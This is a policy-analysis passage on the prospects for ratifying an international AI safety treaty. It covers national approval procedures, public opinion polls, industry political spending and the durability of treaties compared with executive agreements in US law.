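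Neither group thinks governments are ready to sign. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up the American lead in AI and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related MIRI text from *If Anyone Builds It*, predicts that governments will divide the provisions among several treaties. They could then start with the easier parts, but each treaty might need its own approval.

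### Approval in the United States and China

Both proposals depend on American and Chinese participation. A president who wanted to avoid the Senate's two-thirds rule might use another legal form, but some provisions would need an act of Congress either way. Both houses would have to pass legislation to fund inspectors or to make it a crime for an American company to train a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed such a law, and Congress did not pass it until October 1998, eighteen months after the Senate approved the treaty. So 67 votes in the Senate would not be enough if a majority of the House of Representatives refused to legislate.

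Scholefield and colleagues cite the Chemical Weapons Convention's short-notice inspections as a precedent for AI. The Senate attached a search-warrant condition to that convention, and senators would probably raise the same concern about AI inspections. Data centres hold trade secrets and may run military work, so their owners would also have strong reasons to object. A ban on certain research could be challenged under the constitutional protection of free speech, and no inspection procedure would resolve that problem.

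Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which has about 170 members, decides whether to ratify important treaties. A 1990 law requires the committee's approval for treaties that are political or that conflict with Chinese law, among others. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve many lesser agreements. An AI safety treaty would almost certainly go to the Standing Committee.

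In China, the vote itself would be a small obstacle, because the Communist Party's leaders settle such questions before the committee meets. Yet China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and still has not ratified it, although its government announced in 2000 that it had sent the treaty to the legislature. Outside observers usually attribute this to the American refusal to ratify, not to opposition among the legislators. An AI treaty could stall in the same way if China and the United States each waited for the other to ratify. They could reduce that risk by depositing their ratifications on the same day.

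### Approval in the European Union and Britain

The EU took twenty months to ratify the Framework Convention after signing it. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, Parliament consented in March 2026, and the member governments adopted the final decision in April. Those governments vote in the Council, where a qualified majority is usually enough. They must be unanimous if the agreement covers a subject on which the EU legislates unanimously, such as most foreign and security policy.

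A safety treaty might not follow the same route. Scholefield and colleagues would ideally have it cover military models, but the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council's decision on the Framework Convention says that governments should assess the division of powers afresh for every future AI agreement. If a safety treaty fell partly under national powers, the EU would probably conclude it as a "mixed agreement", which the EU and all 27 member states would each have to ratify through their own procedures.

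Mixed agreements give opponents more chances to block them. In April 2016, 61 per cent of Dutch voters rejected the EU's association agreement with Ukraine in an advisory referendum. EU leaders responded with a decision clarifying, among other things, that the agreement did not promise Ukraine EU membership. The Dutch parliament approved the agreement in 2017. The Netherlands has since abolished the law that allowed the referendum.

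In Britain, the government ratifies treaties, but the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament a chance to object. Ministers must normally put a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against it, ministers have to explain why they still want to ratify, and another 21 days begin. The Commons can delay ratification indefinitely by repeating this vote. If only the House of Lords objects, ministers must explain themselves but can then ratify. But no vote takes place automatically, and the government controls most of the Commons timetable.

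Treaties do not change British law by themselves. To prohibit large training runs or let foreign inspectors into a company's data centre, the government would probably need an act of Parliament. Members of both houses could amend the bill but not the treaty. A government with a secure majority could still pass the bill much more easily than a US president could get a treaty through the Senate.

### A possible Swiss referendum

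Among these five countries, opponents could most easily force a popular vote in Switzerland. Parliament approves important treaties first. If a treaty requires new federal laws or contains important legal rules, opponents then have 100 days to collect 50,000 signatures for a referendum, which a simple majority of voters decides. Eight cantons, the Swiss equivalent of states, can also demand one. Opponents used this procedure against a free trade agreement with Indonesia, which 51.6 per cent of voters approved in March 2021.

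The Framework Convention could face a Swiss referendum. The Swiss government decided in February 2025 to ratify it and asked officials to prepare the necessary changes to Swiss law for consultation by the end of 2026. A strict safety treaty would almost certainly require federal legislation, which would also open it to a referendum. The constitution also requires a referendum, with majorities of both voters and cantons, before Switzerland joins a "supranational community" or an organisation for collective security. Lawyers could disagree about whether either category includes a council with power to change AI limits.

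Swiss opponents could point to a local model that Scher and colleagues' ban would have prohibited. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a public language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is over the ban's limit.

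The effect of a Swiss No on other countries would depend on the treaty's entry-into-force rule. Under a rule like the test ban's, a No in one listed country could block the treaty for the rest. Scher and colleagues instead propose that the United States and China begin and that other countries join over time, under pressure if necessary. Swiss voters could then keep their country out of the agreement but not stop it. They might have to weigh losing imported AI chips against being free to train their own models.

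## Voters, companies and parties on an international AI agreement

Most people in the countries that matter most to an AI treaty want governments to regulate AI. Support for international rules over national ones is much weaker, and Americans are almost evenly divided on whether to coordinate with other countries at all. No government has published the text of a strict safety treaty, so nobody has had to campaign for or against one. Evidence about such a treaty's chances has to come from polls on related questions and from fights over domestic rules.

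### A choice experiment in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two proposals whose features a computer has picked at random. Each proposal for regulating AI had three features:

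- Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation.
- Either governments or technology firms would develop it.
- It would regulate AI at either the national or the international level.

Each person saw nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. If people did not care about a feature, proposals with it would win about half the time.

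Proposals aimed at safety won about 56 per cent of the time, and those aimed at innovation about 44 per cent. In about 43 per cent of pairs, however, both proposals had the same purpose, so people could not choose between safety and innovation. When the purposes differed, people must have chosen safety roughly 60 per cent of the time.

The preference for international rules was only about a quarter as strong, or 53 to 47 when the two proposals differed. It was clearest for warfare. It was also almost 3 points stronger for whichever topic came last in the survey than for whichever came first. That difference is nearly as large as the average preference, which suggests that people hold this view loosely.

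The averages also combine countries with different preferences. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international regulation, but those in the United States and China, the two countries whose participation a safety treaty would need most, did not. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation. Americans were among the strongest supporters of safety over innovation, while in China the preference for safety was too small to be statistically clear.

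Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach of innovation, industry leadership and national flexibility is "least consistent with public preferences, including among US respondents". Their results support this on the first two points, because Americans preferred safety to innovation and government authority to industry leadership, but not on national flexibility.

About four in ten respondents failed a demanding attention check, but excluding them made little difference to the results. A bigger limitation is that the proposals did not state a price, name any partners or provide for inspectors. "International level" could mean anything from shared guidelines to a binding ban.

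### What American pollsters asked

Fox News (2026) asked registered voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI and acting independently. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, which favours stronger oversight, asked about coordinating with allies. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about a weapons treaty. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked members of a panel run by the research organisation RAND whom they would trust with advanced AI.

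| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, May 2026 | 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | Coordinate with other countries, or act independently? | 51% coordinate, 49% act independently |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels | Support or oppose coordinating with allies on AI standards? | 55% support, 26% oppose |
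| Program for Public Consultation, July–August 2025 | 1,202 adults from opt-in online panels | Should the US work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an agency to enforce it? | 74% in favour |
| Sargent and colleagues, March–April 2025 | 2,000 adults from RAND's panel | Who would you trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI? | "None of the above" came first, ahead of multinational and public–private partnerships |

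The Fox News and AI Policy Institute results are more similar than they look. Fox News pushed people to choose between coordinating and acting independently, while almost a fifth of the institute's respondents neither supported nor opposed coordination. The institute also asked about "allies", which sounds safer than Fox News's "other countries". This may explain why the institute found a gap of only 6 points between Democrats and Republicans. In the Fox News poll, six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

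The 74 per cent support for a weapons treaty is the most encouraging figure for advocates of an AI agreement, especially because Republicans (75 per cent) and Democrats (77 per cent) hardly differed. But lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control, are an unusually unpopular use of AI. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, about six military uses. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, and people were much more willing to accept the other uses. A treaty that restricted military AI in general, or the civilian models that companies sell, might not get as much support.

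Sargent and colleagues take their result as a sign that Americans accept international oversight even while they want their country to lead. More than half of those who chose an option other than "none of the above" picked one of the two partnerships. But the question was about who should run advanced AI, not who should set rules for it. The paper also counts "none of the above" as no opinion, although some people may have chosen it because they trusted nobody on the list.

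### Why support for regulation is not support for a treaty

Large majorities of Americans want stricter rules for AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 per cent of 1,330 adults surveyed said the government had done too little to regulate it, and 53 per cent of Republicans agreed. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 per cent would make companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. People had little confidence in either party to manage AI, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

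The Fox News poll is the most direct evidence that these majorities do not carry over to a treaty, because it asked the same people both kinds of question. Eighty per cent of respondents, including 77 per cent of Republicans, put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation, but most Republicans did not want to coordinate with other countries. A Republican senator could therefore vote for strict domestic rules and against a treaty, and most Republican voters would agree with both votes.

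Support for a policy also depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute gave people a choice between safety standards for advanced AI and a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Standards won by 66 per cent to 21. The same ban beat no regulation by 63 per cent to 17. When interviewers offered no alternative, 82 per cent supported a similar policy, agreeing that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could show that they controlled it.

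Supporters of a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, which would stop the training of more powerful models, would like voters to compare it with uncontrolled development. Opponents could instead offer American safety standards, which the United States could write and change by itself. In Putnam's terms, good domestic regulation would make having no agreement more comfortable, so a treaty might lose votes. But regulation could also help a treaty by giving companies and legislators experience with the rules that the treaty would extend to other countries.

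### How opinion might change in a campaign

None of the questions in the table mentioned foreign inspectors, limits on training or China as a partner. Opponents of a treaty would raise all three, and they would have the usual advantage of needing to attack only the least popular parts of the text.

Distrust of China would be an obvious theme for opponents of an agreement. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) used parallel surveys in the United States and China, and found that people in each country trusted their own government most and the rival's least. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74 per cent of Americans, including two thirds of Democrats, did not trust China's ruling party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. After respondents considered the threat of China leading the world in AI, the share who wanted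 development to go as fast as possible rose by 14 points, but only to 33 per cent. The group had an interest in that result.

People who doubt that a rival will comply may still want an agreement. The Maryland researchers gave respondents arguments for and against the treaty, including a warning that enemies who kept autonomous weapons could gain the upper hand. Between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against the treaty convincing, but 74 per cent still favoured it. For *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed about 3,000 people in each of the United States and China. They found that people cared how much other countries contributed, but concluded from an experiment that news of other countries' failures was unlikely to destroy support.

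Both results probably overstate how well an AI treaty would hold up. The Maryland respondents read balanced arguments that experts had checked, which few voters do during a campaign. And a country that misses a climate target gains some money, whereas one that secretly trains a powerful model might gain a military advantage.

AI polls rarely mention costs, so it is harder to judge from them how costs would affect support. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not what a household might lose. In survey experiments on climate agreements in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, support depended more on costs than on anything else. Many Americans would also see lost leadership in AI as a drawback. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54 per cent of Republicans and 34 per cent of Democrats called it extremely or very important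 for the United States to lead the world in AI. Three times as many Americans thought China was more advanced than the United States as thought the reverse. Opponents of a treaty could tell people who think China is ahead that it would keep the United States behind, while supporters could tell them that it would hold China back.

Arguments about sovereignty would probably divide voters more than change their minds. Lundgren and Tallberg asked people whether their countries should cooperate on global problems even at some cost to national sovereignty. Those who said yes preferred international AI rules more strongly. Arguments about sovereignty would therefore appeal mostly to people who already supported international rules less, many of whom vote Republican in the United States.

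Endorsements may matter more than any of these arguments. In Colombia, support for a proposal fell by 13 points when interviewers mentioned that the FARC had endorsed it. Any AI treaty with China would have Beijing's endorsement and the signature of an American president whom about half the country dislikes. AI has been less partisan than other issues so far. In the Annenberg survey, 24 per cent thought Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation about the same as Donald Trump, a larger share than for any other policy. But Democrats were 65 points more likely than Republicans to say she would have done better. Many people therefore already judge AI policy by who is making it.

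*AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, an earlier survey experiment on competition with China, found that most messages had little effect on opinion. Only one made people less willing to invest in military AI. Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw AI as risky would oppose its military uses, but those people were slightly more likely to support them, perhaps because they thought their country had to keep up.

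### AI companies and the 2026 midterm elections

AI companies disagree about regulation, and sometimes people at the same company disagree too. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI among the leaders who had called for more government oversight. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a political network that favors light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and gets much of its money from Anthropic.

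Both networks work through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections. The most expensive race was the Democratic primary for a New York House seat. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

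In the general election, Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most the network spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

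Most Republicans in close races lost whichever network had supported them, so Public First overstated the results when it called them a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) makes the related argument that most of the technology money in competitive races went to losing candidates. But about $170 million of White's $250 million total came from the cryptocurrency industry, so it is mainly evidence about that industry. The elections suggest that a member of Congress can support AI regulation and survive an expensive campaign by its opponents. They provide little evidence about a treaty, which was not an issue in these races.

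On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. A treaty that limited training would reduce the need for new data centres, so people who oppose them might support it. But many opponents object to the effect on their electricity bills or neighbourhood, and would be satisfied if a company built the data centre elsewhere. The AI Policy Institute found that support for banning a local data centre fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems followed safety, transparency and job-protection rules.

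### Unions and national security officials

American unions have pressed for limits on AI at work. Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike in 2023 partly over how studios could use it, and in 2025 the AFL–CIO opposed a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Unions have mainly worried about jobs, pay and surveillance by employers. A limit on training new models would do little about the models that employers already use, so a safety treaty would not automatically win unions' support. It might also divide them, since construction workers benefit when data centres are built.

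National security officials would have more influence over the Senate. In the test ban debate, senators on both sides relied on military commanders and the directors of the weapons laboratories. Officials responsible for military AI have so far resisted outside limits. The Program for Public Consultation notes that the US government has opposed a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and began a programme to develop such weapons in 2023. In 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled publicly with Anthropic, which wanted to restrict how the armed forces used its models.

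Officials might still support some agreements despite that record. They may want to know what China is training, which they could learn through inspections. But they would be much less willing to let foreign inspectors see which models the American armed forces use.

### The parties and the Sanders bill

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence permanently. According to Cappelletti, the bill's definition covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Companies would have to pause development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and would then need federal approval to release such systems.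 Some violations could lead to 20 years in prison.

Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for the company, thought the most likely outcome of current development was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill still had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had failed to agree on much weaker rules.

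The bill would bind only the United States, but Sanders said that avoiding the most dangerous AI would ultimately require cooperation with China. He compared this with Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is awkward for Sanders, because if Kreps and colleagues are right about hawkish presidents, a Republican like Reagan could win approval for an AI agreement more easily than a Democrat.

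President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight of AI companies. In September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, while China endorsed multilateral oversight, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. A year later Trump agreed to a dialogue with China on AI risks, so his administration seems to object less to bilateral talks than to international institutions.

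Neither party is united on AI. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon attended the same conference on AI as Sanders that month. Among Democrats, Sanders and Casar represent the progressive wing, while governors who may run for president in 2028 have proposed their own rules. Gavin Newsom of California, for example, signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. A treaty would need support from both Democrats who want limits on AI and Republicans who fear losing control of it. Either group could support domestic oversight without agreeing to share control of the rules with other governments.

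### The line-up compared with Kyoto

Manufacturers, unions and farm organisations all attacked the draft Kyoto treaty. The AI industry is more divided, and some of those who would have to obey limits are asking for them. Barrett (2026) reports that on the day Sanders released his bill, technology executives urged the United Nations to act (*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Such appeals make it harder for opponents to claim that only people who do not understand AI want to restrict it. They also give senators some political cover, as the AFL–CIO's opposition to Kyoto did for Democrats who opposed that treaty.

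The Senate's two objections to Kyoto, China's exemption and the cost to the American economy, could easily return in some form in a debate over an AI treaty. The draft AI treaties would bind China from the start, so opponents would have to argue that China would cheat. Their economic case would probably be stronger, because investors have put enormous sums into chips and data centres that a strict limit on training would make less valuable.

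The industry's present divisions might disappear once companies see the text of a specific treaty. A company can ask for oversight because it fears an accident, expects rules to burden its smaller competitors more, or wants one national standard. None of these reasons would necessarily lead it to accept a ban on training its next model. Chip makers and cloud computing companies would have a clear reason to oppose such a ban, because they earn more as models get larger. A treaty that required audits but allowed training to continue would hurt these companies less and might keep the support of the developers who have asked for oversight.

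## Treaty, statute or executive agreement: which legal form lasts

A US president who negotiates an AI agreement might not need the support of 67 senators. More than 90 per cent of the country's binding international agreements never go to the Senate as treaties, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a Congressional Research Service report. But when a president makes an agreement without Congress, the next president can usually end it alone. Presidents have also abandoned several treaties that the Senate approved, so the slower Senate route may not protect an agreement any better.

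### The four forms

| Form | Who approves it | What it can bind at home | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Same rank as a federal statute if courts can apply it directly; otherwise Congress must pass a law | In practice the president can withdraw alone, on the treaty's terms |
| Congressional–executive agreement | Majorities in both houses, before or after the negotiations | Same rank as a federal statute, with the same limit | Depends partly on the statute; the president's power to withdraw alone is disputed |
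| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | Can override state law, but usually not a federal statute on a subject that belongs to Congress | The president withdraws alone |
| Political commitment | The president or other officials | Nothing; existing law still applies | The president drops it at any time |

The first three forms are equally binding under international law, but their effects at home differ. Even a treaty the Senate has approved may change nothing at home by itself. Lawyers call a provision "self-executing" if American courts can apply it without further legislation. If a provision is not self-executing and Congress passes no law to carry it out, the United States can break a treaty that the Senate approved. Congress can also override a treaty at home by passing a later statute that conflicts with it.

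A congressional–executive agreement usually needs more than a simple majority in the Senate, because opponents can prolong debate on an ordinary bill unless 60 senators vote to end it. That is about seven fewer Senate votes than a treaty needs, but the agreement must also pass the House. Congress has sometimes passed special rules that limit debate on trade agreements, but it has no such rules for AI agreements.

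Courts have never settled which subjects require a treaty. Mulligan cites the law professor John Yoo, who argues that arms control requires one. Congress has not consistently followed that view, and it used a joint resolution to approve a 1972 agreement limiting long-range missiles. But a 1961 law forbids a president to accept militarily significant limits on American armaments without a treaty or an act of Congress, so a president could not safely use an executive agreement to limit military AI unless the limits were minor.

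### How the Paris Agreement avoided a Senate vote

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own emissions target and reports on its progress. The targets are not legally binding. Biniaz (2019), in *The Paris Agreement*, explains that before the talks ended, the Obama administration told a Senate committee it would treat the result as an executive agreement if the targets remained non-binding. Biniaz was the State Department's lead climate lawyer and helped negotiate the text.

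In Biniaz's view, the president's constitutional powers and the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992, gave him clear authority to join the Paris Agreement, and existing statutes added to that authority. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, instead call Paris a "sole" executive agreement, one that rests only on the president's own powers. A court would have had more reason to question the agreement if it rested on those powers alone, but a later president could withdraw in either case.

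Biniaz argues that the Paris Agreement respected the Byrd–Hagel resolution in spirit, although the resolution technically did not apply to non-binding targets. All countries took part, and a government that foresaw serious economic harm could lower its own target. Chuck Hagel told a House hearing in 2019 that the agreement met the resolution's requirements, though he was not a neutral judge, having served as Obama's defence secretary.

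The claim is right about the text but less convincing about what senators had wanted. Paris treated the United States and China alike by making neither country's target binding. This removed the American obligation that senators had objected to, but it did not secure the Chinese obligation that Robert Byrd had demanded. Obama had set a target of cutting emissions by 26–28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. President Trump called the economic burden "draconian" when he announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, though he could have stayed in and chosen an easier target.

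The Paris Agreement's withdrawal clause delayed President Trump's exit. A country cannot give notice during its first three years in the agreement, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The United States therefore remained a party until 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. President Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and membership resumed on 19 February 2021, after a gap of 107 days.

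By Trump's second term, the new three-year period had run out. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notification to the other parties, records that he gave notice of withdrawal on 27 January 2025, to take effect a year later. The same clause had kept the country in for most of his first term, but this time it delayed withdrawal by only a year.

### Treaties that presidents left without a Senate vote

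The Senate consented to the UN climate convention with no recorded opposition, and the first Trump administration stayed in it. On 7 January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave. A later United Nations notice, also titled *United States of America* (2026), dates the formal notification to 27 February 2026, so the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027. No other country has announced that it will leave.

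The United States remains a party until then, but it had largely stopped acting like one before it gave notice. It missed important meetings in 2025 and failed to submit a required emissions report, as Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith note in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*.

Presidents had already left several arms control treaties in the same way. None of the withdrawals below went to a vote in the Senate.

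| Agreement | US form | In effect for the United States | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limiting missile defences | Senate treaty | 1972–2002 | George W. Bush, to build missile defences |
| INF Treaty, banning land-based medium-range missiles | Senate treaty | 1988–2019 | Trump, after accusing Russia of violating it |
| Open Skies Treaty, allowing observation flights | Senate treaty | 2002–2020 | Trump, after accusing Russia of violating it |
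| UN climate convention | Senate treaty | 1994 to February 2027 | Trump |
| Paris Agreement | Executive agreement | 2016–2020 and 2021–2026 | Trump, twice |
| Iran nuclear deal | Political commitment | 2016–2018 | Trump |

The US Constitution sets out how to make a treaty but not how to end one. In 1979 Senator Barry Goldwater sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding who had the power. A district court dismissed a similar challenge over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

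Most legal scholars think a president may withdraw alone if the treaty permits withdrawal and neither the Senate nor Congress has restricted it. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, argues instead for a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving an agreement would require approval comparable to that needed to join it. For a Senate treaty, that would mean the consent of Congress or of two thirds of the Senate. No court has adopted this rule.

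Congress has tried to restrict withdrawal by statute. In 2019 it required the administration to give four months' warning before starting to leave the Open Skies Treaty. The Justice Department said the requirement interfered with the president's exclusive powers, and the administration did not comply. A 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without a two-thirds Senate vote or an act of Congress, but no president has yet tested it.

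Senate consent may still make it easier to rejoin a treaty after withdrawing. Galbraith argues that the Senate's 1992 vote remains valid after a withdrawal, so a future president could rejoin the climate convention without asking the Senate again. Nevitt and Patel calculate that the United States could be back in both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days. The argument is plausible because the Senate's resolution did not limit its consent to one period of membership. But nobody has tried this with a treaty the Senate approved, and Congress could pass a law to prevent it.

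The Senate treaties in the table lasted between 18 and almost 33 years, much longer than the other two agreements. This is weak evidence that treaties last longer, because the table includes only agreements that presidents chose to leave, and the older ones began before the political parties were so divided over climate change and arms control.

### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment. Congress passed a law giving itself time to review the deal, and that September 58 senators voted to end debate and move ahead with rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed.

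The deal therefore took effect even though most senators opposed it. In an open letter that March, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke an executive agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Trump left the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Biden tried to revive it but could not reach an agreement with Iran.

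A Senate treaty would have been harder to dismiss as one president's policy, but Obama could not have obtained one because 58 senators opposed the Iran deal. Realistically, he could choose only a vulnerable deal or none. The deal he made limited Iran's programme for more than two years before the United States left.

### How long treaties and executive agreements survive

A few famous withdrawals cannot show which form usually lasts longer. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* examined 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012, of which only about 400, or 5 per cent, were Senate treaties. Nyarko took the agreements from the State Department's annual list of those in force and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list. A fifth of the agreements had ended by the close of the study.

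Nyarko used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. It can include agreements that are still in force, whose final length nobody knows yet. His main model has this form:

risk of ending = baseline risk × e^(βT + other factors)

*T* is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement, and β measures the difference the form makes. The other factors include the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate. For agreements signed when that support was weak, β was about −1.3. Since e^−1.3 is about 0.27, a treaty's risk of ending at any given time was about 27 per cent of a comparable executive agreement's. When support was stronger, the figure was 31 per cent.

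In Nyarko's model, a typical agreement has a 14 per cent chance of ending by the close of the study if it is a treaty and a 40 per cent chance if it is an executive agreement. (Nyarko also gives figures of 15 and 50 per cent, but these are cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over time and are not probabilities.) He could not distinguish executive agreements that Congress had authorised from those that rested on the president's own authority. Treaties still lasted longer when he removed the shortest-lived executive agreements, up to a tenth of the total.

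Nyarko argues that presidents will make the effort to win over two thirds of the Senate only for promises they intend to keep. If so, the treaty's advantage should be greatest when votes are hardest to get. The gap between 27 and 31 per cent fits this prediction, but it is small, and Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that Nyarko's study ignores how long governments meant each agreement to last. For example, the United States used short executive agreements to supply surplus food to developing countries, and replaced them as prices and needs changed. It signed four with Taiwan between 1956 and 1967. Nyarko's method would count each of these as a failure if it fell within the period he studied, even though the cooperation continued.

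Koremenos supported the objection with a random sample of international agreements, 76 of which included the United States. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to concern unpredictable matters and to have a fixed end date. Nyarko controlled for subject, but this only partly addresses the objection, because agreements on the same subject can have very different intended lengths. Koremenos adds that a permanent treaty may last because it requires little of its members, as many human rights treaties do.

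The treaties in the study also had support from both parties, because an agreement needs 67 Senate votes to become a treaty. That support may have kept them in force, whatever their legal form. So although the study is good evidence that treaties last longer, it is weak evidence that the treaty form is the reason. A president who managed to get an unpopular AI agreement through the Senate should not expect it to last as long as the average treaty.

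### Which AI duties would need a statute

Most of the duties in a strict AI safety agreement would fall on companies, and a president needs legal authority to impose them. Applying Mulligan's account of the general rules to the duties in the draft AI treaties suggests the following division.

| Duty | New act of Congress? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share what the government knows about AI incidents | Probably not | Officials already hold the information |
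| Restrict exports of AI chips | Mostly not | Existing law gives the president broad power over exports |
| License large training runs | Yes | No federal law requires developers to get a licence |
| Let inspectors into private data centres | Yes, unless the owners agree | Officials need legal power to enter, and the Constitution limits searches |
| Fine or imprison violators | Yes | Courts have said that a treaty cannot create crimes by itself |
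| Pay for an inspectorate | Yes, unless Congress has already provided the money | Only Congress can authorise spending |

Presidents can sometimes apply an old law to a new purpose. Biden's order on reporting large training runs, since rescinded, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. A licensing system created by a similar order would be just as easy to cancel.

Congress would also have to write the new AI law precisely. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention against a woman who spread toxic chemicals on a romantic rival's mailbox. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because it doubted Congress had meant the law to cover a local crime. A court could similarly read a vague AI law as excluding small developers or university laboratories.

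The need for a statute weakens the case for a treaty, because both houses would have to vote on the statute separately from the Senate's vote on the treaty. With a congressional–executive agreement, one bill could approve the agreement and create the licences, inspections and penalties.

The statute might also outlast the agreement. If a later president withdrew, developers would still need licences until Congress changed the law, unless the law made that requirement depend on American membership. The president could neglect to enforce the law but could not repeal it. The withdrawals described above are poor tests of this protection, because neither Paris nor the Iran deal had a comparable law behind it.

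### Whether provisional application could fill the gap

Governments can agree to apply a treaty, or part of it, before it enters into force. The International Law Commission's *Guide to Provisional Application of Treaties* (2021) sets out the rules for this provisional application, which is usually binding. According to a United Nations record, the commission's special rapporteur on the subject considered that it creates the same rights and duties as a treaty in force, and that a state is responsible if it breaches them.

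Governments can apply an agreement provisionally for a long time. They applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. The EU was already applying parts of its association agreement with Ukraine when Dutch voters rejected it in 2016, and it continued to apply them while leaders looked for a solution.

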